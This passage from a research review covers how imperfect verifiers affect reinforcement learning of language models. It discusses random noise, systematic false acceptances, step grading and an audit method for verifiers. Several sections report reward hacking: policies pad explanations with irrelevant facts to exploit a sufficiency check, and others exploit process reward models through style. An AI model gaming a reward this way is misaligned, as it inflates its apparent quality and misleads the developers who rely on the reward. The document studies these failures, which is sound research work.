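Li and colleagues then compared two ways to repair a verifier that had both kinds of error. One repair removed the shared error, and the other removed the same number of scattered errors. Removing the shared error led to accuracy 8 points higher than removing the scattered ones, or 38 points higher at the faster learning rate. The verifier's reward stayed above 97% in every case, so a developer watching that reward wouldn't have noticed the difference.

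If this holds for larger models, some of the faults described earlier are much more worrying than others. A gap in one Wikipedia article affects a few questions, but an entailment model that favours vague claims may do so on every question. Li and colleagues haven't tested this on a real language model, where a shared error would be a general habit of reasoning rather than one identical answer.

### Studies that found little harm

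Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short Python programs. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for a group of answers. With a 20% chance of reversal, the final score was within a point of the score without reversals, and with a 30% chance it was about two points lower. It was much lower at 40% and above.

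This kind of noise is easy to average out. Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage, so with a 20% chance of reversal the average update still points the right way, at 60% of its normal strength. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a question came up, so the policy had no consistent errors to exploit. They say their controlled experiments don't cover persistent blind spots.

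They came closer to that situation when they replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. A 30-billion-parameter judge worked nearly as well as the real tests (a best score of 0.871 versus 0.900). With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the reward from the judge kept rising. Each judge had only one run, but the result resembles what happened with the weak medical verifier in the rubric study by Mahmoud and colleagues.

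Persistent errors aren't always harmful either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined incomplete test suites that pass the same faulty programs every time. According to Gupta and Joshi, the errors inflated the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out problems, and the policy didn't learn to exploit them further over 800 steps. Li and colleagues hypothesize that this is because each faulty suite applies to only one task.

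Most of these findings are therefore compatible. Random noise does little lasting damage when $a+b$ is well below 1 and training is long enough to make up for slower progress. Systematic false acceptances are dangerous when the policy already produces the trigger fairly often, when the trigger works reliably, and probably when it works on many questions.

The effect of noise also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that a Qwen model scored 76% on MATH problems without noise and still reached 72% when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, while a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed. The simple formula doesn't predict that collapse. Of the 46 training studies they reviewed, 44 used a Qwen model, so claims that noise is harmless may not hold for other models.

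### Whether false rejections are worse

By contrast, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, concluded that false rejections do more damage than false acceptances and that generating more answers per question can't make up for the errors. They trained two small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics with random checking error rates from 0% to 50%.

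The evidence that false rejections do more harm than false acceptances is weak. Each setting was run only once, and the results were summarised with a fitted formula. For the larger model, the formula predicts that 30% false acceptances would raise accuracy by 8.5 points compared with exact grades, and that 30% false rejections would raise it by 7.8. Gains that large from wrong grades are hard to believe, and they differ by only 0.7 points. For the smaller model the ranking is reversed, with predicted losses of about 6 points from false acceptances and 2 from false rejections.

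Which type of random error does more harm also varies in other experiments. Egashira and colleagues found that random false acceptances hurt Qwen slightly more, while random false rejections hurt OLMo more. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Rate or Fate?* found false acceptances more harmful when the gap was the same.

False rejections are still worth fixing. *TinyV* found them widespread in one large mathematics dataset, and Gupta and Joshi report that repairing them raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. But a policy can often avoid a systematic false rejection by changing its format or language and still has to get the answer right, whereas a systematic false acceptance lets it be rewarded for a wrong answer.

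### From answers to steps

Nearly all of these experiments gave each answer a single grade. The gap formula also applies to a single step, but the effect on training then depends on how the step grades are combined. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones, at random. The gap for a single step is 0.85. If every step must pass for the answer to pass, a sound ten-step answer passes about 60% of the time, and one with a single bad step passes about 6% of the time. The gap for the whole answer is therefore only 0.54.

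If the reward is the share of steps that pass, a single checking error changes it less, but the average rewards for the sound and flawed answers are also closer together, at 0.95 and 0.865. One false rejection in the sound answer gives it the same reward as a correctly graded flawed one.

Systematic errors could well do more harm when each step is graded. A policy can use "Certainly" only once to get a whole answer accepted, but it can repeat an easily accepted kind of step as often as the reward allows, as FaithRL's policy did with its paraphrases. Some direct evidence shows policies exploiting process reward models. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that lost 43% of its reward gain when its responses were reworded, so much of the gain had come from style. In another case, a small model's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71% to 31% when a process reward model provided the reward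 for whole answers.

These experiments don't show which errors in grading steps lead to a delay, a plateau or a collapse in training. To find out, researchers would need to repeat them on a task where the correct grade is known for every step as well as for the final answer.

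## A test with an exact list of the reasons behind each decision

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, came close to this with a task in which a program can grade both a decision and the reasons for it. The task uses access rules that allow or block AI agents' actions, such as sending an email or transferring money. The policy reads a request, the rules and the decision, then writes two to four sentences explaining the decision.

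Each request consists of ten facts, including the tool the agent wants to use, the destination, the user's role and whether the message contains login details. These facts can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a computer to work out the decision in every case, and therefore which facts were enough to produce it.

### Minimal sufficient reasons

A set of facts is sufficient if it guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. It is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any fact from it would break that guarantee. To find these reasons, the program tries sets of facts from the smallest to the largest. It holds the facts in each set fixed and checks the decision for every combination of values the other facts can take.

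Suppose a rule blocks any email that contains a password and goes to a public address, regardless of the sender's role. An intern emails a password to a public address, and the rule blocks it. Neither the password nor the public address is sufficient alone, because the rule would allow a password sent to an internal address, or an email without a password sent to a public one. The two facts are sufficient together, so they form the only minimal sufficient reason for the block.

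To score an explanation, let $E$ be the facts it cites, $m$ a minimal sufficient reason, and $U$ all the facts that appear in at least one such reason. Then

$$P = \frac{|E \cap U|}{|E|}, \qquad R = \max_m \frac{|E \cap m|}{|m|}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of cited facts that are relevant. Recall, $R$, is how much the explanation covers of the reason it covers best. The exact reward is the harmonic mean of the two, minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

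| Facts cited | Precision | Recall | Exact reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password, address | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Password, address, role | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Password | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Role | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four explanations can state the right decision and contain only true facts.

### Seven imperfect verifiers

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the exact reward, then trained copies of the same starting model on seven verifiers that each got one thing wrong. Each run lasted 150 steps, with eight explanations per step. The exact program scored every explanation without affecting the training. The table gives the exact score on 96 requests under rules the model had not trained on. Two figures for one verifier in the same cell come from separate runs.

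| Verifier | Judgement it contains | Quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.731 |
| Exact reward | – | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Decision only | The right decision is enough, whatever the reasons | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Any set of facts that guarantees the decision is a good explanation | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Covering one full reason is enough, whatever else the text cites | 0.692 |
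| Noise | Some misreading of which facts a text cites is tolerable | 0.821 (5% per fact); 0.678, 0.648 (15%); 0.641 (30%) |
| Coarse categories | Similar facts, such as personal and financial data, are interchangeable | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | A rule book with one rule missing is close enough | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | A model can tell which facts a text cites | 0.865 |

The exact reward worked best on average, at 0.871. But its two runs differ by 0.067, so small differences between verifiers mean little.

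### Padding with reasons

By the end of the first sufficiency run, the verifier's average score on the test requests was 0.940, while the true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. That was about 0.20 lower than with the exact reward. Roughly a third of the gap came from the decline, and the rest was improvement the model would have made with the exact reward.

The sufficiency check never penalises an extra fact, because adding facts to a sufficient set can't make it insufficient. Suppose three of the ten facts matter. An explanation that names two of them gets 0.8 from the exact reward, while one that names all ten gets 0.46. The sufficiency check scores the second higher, so a policy that can't reliably identify which facts matter scores best by citing all ten. In the two runs, the average number of cited facts rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. With the exact reward, it fell to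 just under four.

One explanation from late in the run said that an intern without authentication had tried to email personal data and login details to a public website, and that the intern had two earlier violations. It cited eight facts, three of them relevant, and scored 1.00 on the sufficiency check but 0.55 on the exact reward. A reader might well think it thorough, and the extra facts needn't be false, like the irrelevant true claims in long factual answers. Tracking length wouldn't have exposed the padding either, since explanations in that run shortened from 65 words to 57.

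The recall-only check had the same weakness. Its average score reached 0.974, with a true quality of 0.692.

The decision-only check failed differently. The prompt already states the decision, so nearly every explanation repeats it correctly. In 137 of the 150 steps, all eight explanations got the same score, so the policy had nothing to learn from. The policy's quality at the end was about the same as at the start.

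Noise did more harm here than in most of the experiments with random errors. With a 15% chance of misreading each of ten facts, the verifier misreads at least one fact in about 80% of explanations, since $1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$. Quality ended nearly as low as with the sufficiency check. However, a developer would be more likely to notice the problem, because the noisy verifier's scores were low at the end of training, while the sufficiency check's were close to 1.

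The damage from noise also depended on the training settings. With smaller groups, a higher learning rate and no limit on the size of each update, the 15% noise run collapsed to 0.083, and one run with the exact reward also fell, to 0.401.

Verifiers with outdated rules or coarse categories did little harm. They often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations in the right order, and training depends mostly on the ranking within each group. Explanations may still have been worse for the requests that the missing rule covered, which the average could hide.

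The language model, Claude Haiku, also did no measurable harm, but it only listed the facts each explanation cited. The exact program still decided which ones were relevant. This single run therefore provides little evidence about judges that assess the reasoning itself, such as those in the medical systems.

### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues also wanted to know whether they could spot a harmful verifier without training anything. They used templates to write explanations for 60 requests, so they knew exactly which facts each explanation cited. Some cited the right facts, while others cited half of the right facts, all ten facts, only irrelevant ones or none. Some stated the wrong decision.

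They then measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it ranks the worse of two explanations higher when their true quality differs, with a tie counting as half. The four explanations in the password example form six pairs. A decision-only check ties on all six, so its selection error is 0.5, the same as choosing at random. A recall-only check ties on one pair, the exact explanation and the padded one, and ranks the other five correctly, so its selection error is 0.5/6, or about 0.08.

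The audit also measures whether a verifier scores too high or too low on average. In the first audit, which used one hand-written set of rules, the decision-only check had a selection error of 0.504 and the sufficiency check had one of 0.208. The next table comes from a second audit, which used the kind of rules used in training. The loss in the table is the difference from the average quality with the exact reward.

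| Verifier | Selection error | Average score error | Steps with a learning signal | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 9% | 0.158 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 55%, 66% | 0.204, 0.232 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 50% | 0.179 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 100% | 0.193, 0.223 |
| Language model | 0.090 | −0.067 | 83% | 0.006 |
| Outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 89%, 97% | −0.003, 0.031 |
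| Coarse categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 94%, 92% | 0.027, 0.065 |

The verifiers with a low selection error did little damage. Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the pattern with a formula:

$$\text{loss} \approx \beta \, s \, u$$

Here $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps with a learning signal, which a short trial run can estimate. The multiplier $\beta$ is 1.81 for verifiers that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives a loss of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or about 0.207, and the actual loss was 0.204. For the decision-only run, it gives 0.07, less than half the actual loss.

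The researchers ran the second audit after these runs and chose the multipliers to fit them, so the close fit isn't a successful prediction. They conclude that verifiers that score too high do 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking that reaches training. But this conclusion depends on adjusting for steps without a learning signal. Without the adjustment, the sufficiency check and 15% noise had similar selection errors and did similar damage.

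Whether a verifier's scores are too high also depends on which texts are in the audit. The language model's scores were too low on average for the template texts, but too high for the starting model's real explanations (0.884 against a true value of 0.731). The researchers had informally expected the policy to exploit this overscoring, but it did little harm, as the audit had suggested.

The audit doesn't need a trained policy, but it does need the right ranking of the test explanations, which the exact program supplied here.

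### Repeating the experiment

The team rewrote the training software and repeated the experiment in eight other set-ups, some with a second small model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency check led to worse explanations than the exact reward in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. It also led the models to cite more facts every time. The recall-only check did more damage than the sufficiency check in the one set-up where the researchers tried both.

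The size of the loss did not replicate. The sufficiency check led to an average loss of 0.218 in the original runs, but a loss of between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. In the first new set-up, the formula predicted losses of 0.311 for the sufficiency check and 0.389 for the decision-only check, but the actual losses were 0.084 and 0.033. The researchers tested several possible explanations, including the number of trainable weights, numerical precision and the amount of training, but none accounted for the difference. They don't claim that a given selection error causes a given loss.

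The new runs give some support to the idea that scoring too high is worse. With the same training set-up, 15% noise caused a drop of less than 0.02 in both runs, while the sufficiency check caused drops of 0.08 and 0.09. The estimated ratio between the two kinds of damage is 3.2, but the uncertainty range is 1.0 to 10.5.

The models had at most about 4 billion parameters, because an 8-billion-parameter model didn't fit on the team's hardware. All the runs used essentially the same training method, and the policy only had to explain a decision it had already been given. It is therefore unclear whether larger models, or models that reach the decision through their own reasoning, would pad in the same way.

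### The choices behind an exact reward

The exact reward contains no calculation errors, but Arunkumar and colleagues still had to choose what counts as a good explanation. For example, they weighted precision and recall equally, which penalises padding heavily when three of ten facts matter but only lightly when there are few facts to cite.

The effect showed up in tests on five real sets of access rules, some with only three facts per request. The model trained on the sufficiency check still padded, but it had the highest average score of the six versions, at 0.779. The two models trained on the exact reward scored 0.740 and 0.745, and the untrained model scored 0.728. The margins of error overlap, so these results don't show that padding was better, but they do show that a model can pad and still score well on this measure.

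*Procedure without Judgment* (2026), a companion paper by Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, reports padding even though the verifier made no mistakes. A model had to find a minimal sufficient reason by asking how altered requests would turn out, without seeing the rules. The first reward gave more weight to sufficiency and recall than to precision. If the right answer had three facts, adding an unnecessary one scored about 0.76 and leaving one out scored about 0.47, so padding was the safer mistake. After 25 training steps, the reward had risen slightly, but the model answered only 8 of 24 test requests exactly right, down from 14. A new reward gave the exact answer a clearly higher score than any other, but it didn't reliably improve the model. On separate test requests, accuracy rose from 53% to 56% in one run and fell to 6% in another.

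Defining a reason differently can also change which explanation is best. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) describe a college that admits an applicant, Greg, because he passed the entrance exam and met at least one other condition. He met two, having applied before and having work experience, so the decision has two minimal sufficient reasons, each combining the exam with one of these conditions.

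*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) distinguishes facts that preserve a decision from facts whose change would reverse it. Only the exam is necessary in the second sense, because Greg would still have got in if he had lacked only one of the other two. Someone who wants to know what the decision depended on might therefore prefer an explanation that cites only the exam. That explanation would score 0.67 under the exact reward, because it covers half of a sufficient reason.

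People whose requests fail may care more about what to change. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the US. The family has assets over the limit and owns a suitable home, and either fact alone rules them out. A language model's explanation mentions only the assets. Its recall is 1 because it covers one sufficient reason completely, but if the family reduced their assets and reapplied, they would be turned down again. Across 20 language models, 37% of the explanations with full recall cited only facts that could not have reversed the decision, however they were changed.

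This standard hardly penalizes padding, because an explanation that cites every fact the person can change will pass whenever a change could help. Regulators may view long lists differently. In its official interpretation of US lending rules, the CFPB, the consumer finance regulator, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. It sets no fixed number, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

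The list of minimal reasons also depends on which situations count as possible. Arunkumar and colleagues include every combination of the ten facts, however unlikely. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) excludes combinations that can't occur, which can make the reasons shorter. If nobody could email a password to an internal address, the password alone would guarantee the block in the earlier example. The score for the explanation that cited both the password and the address would then drop from 1 to 0.67.
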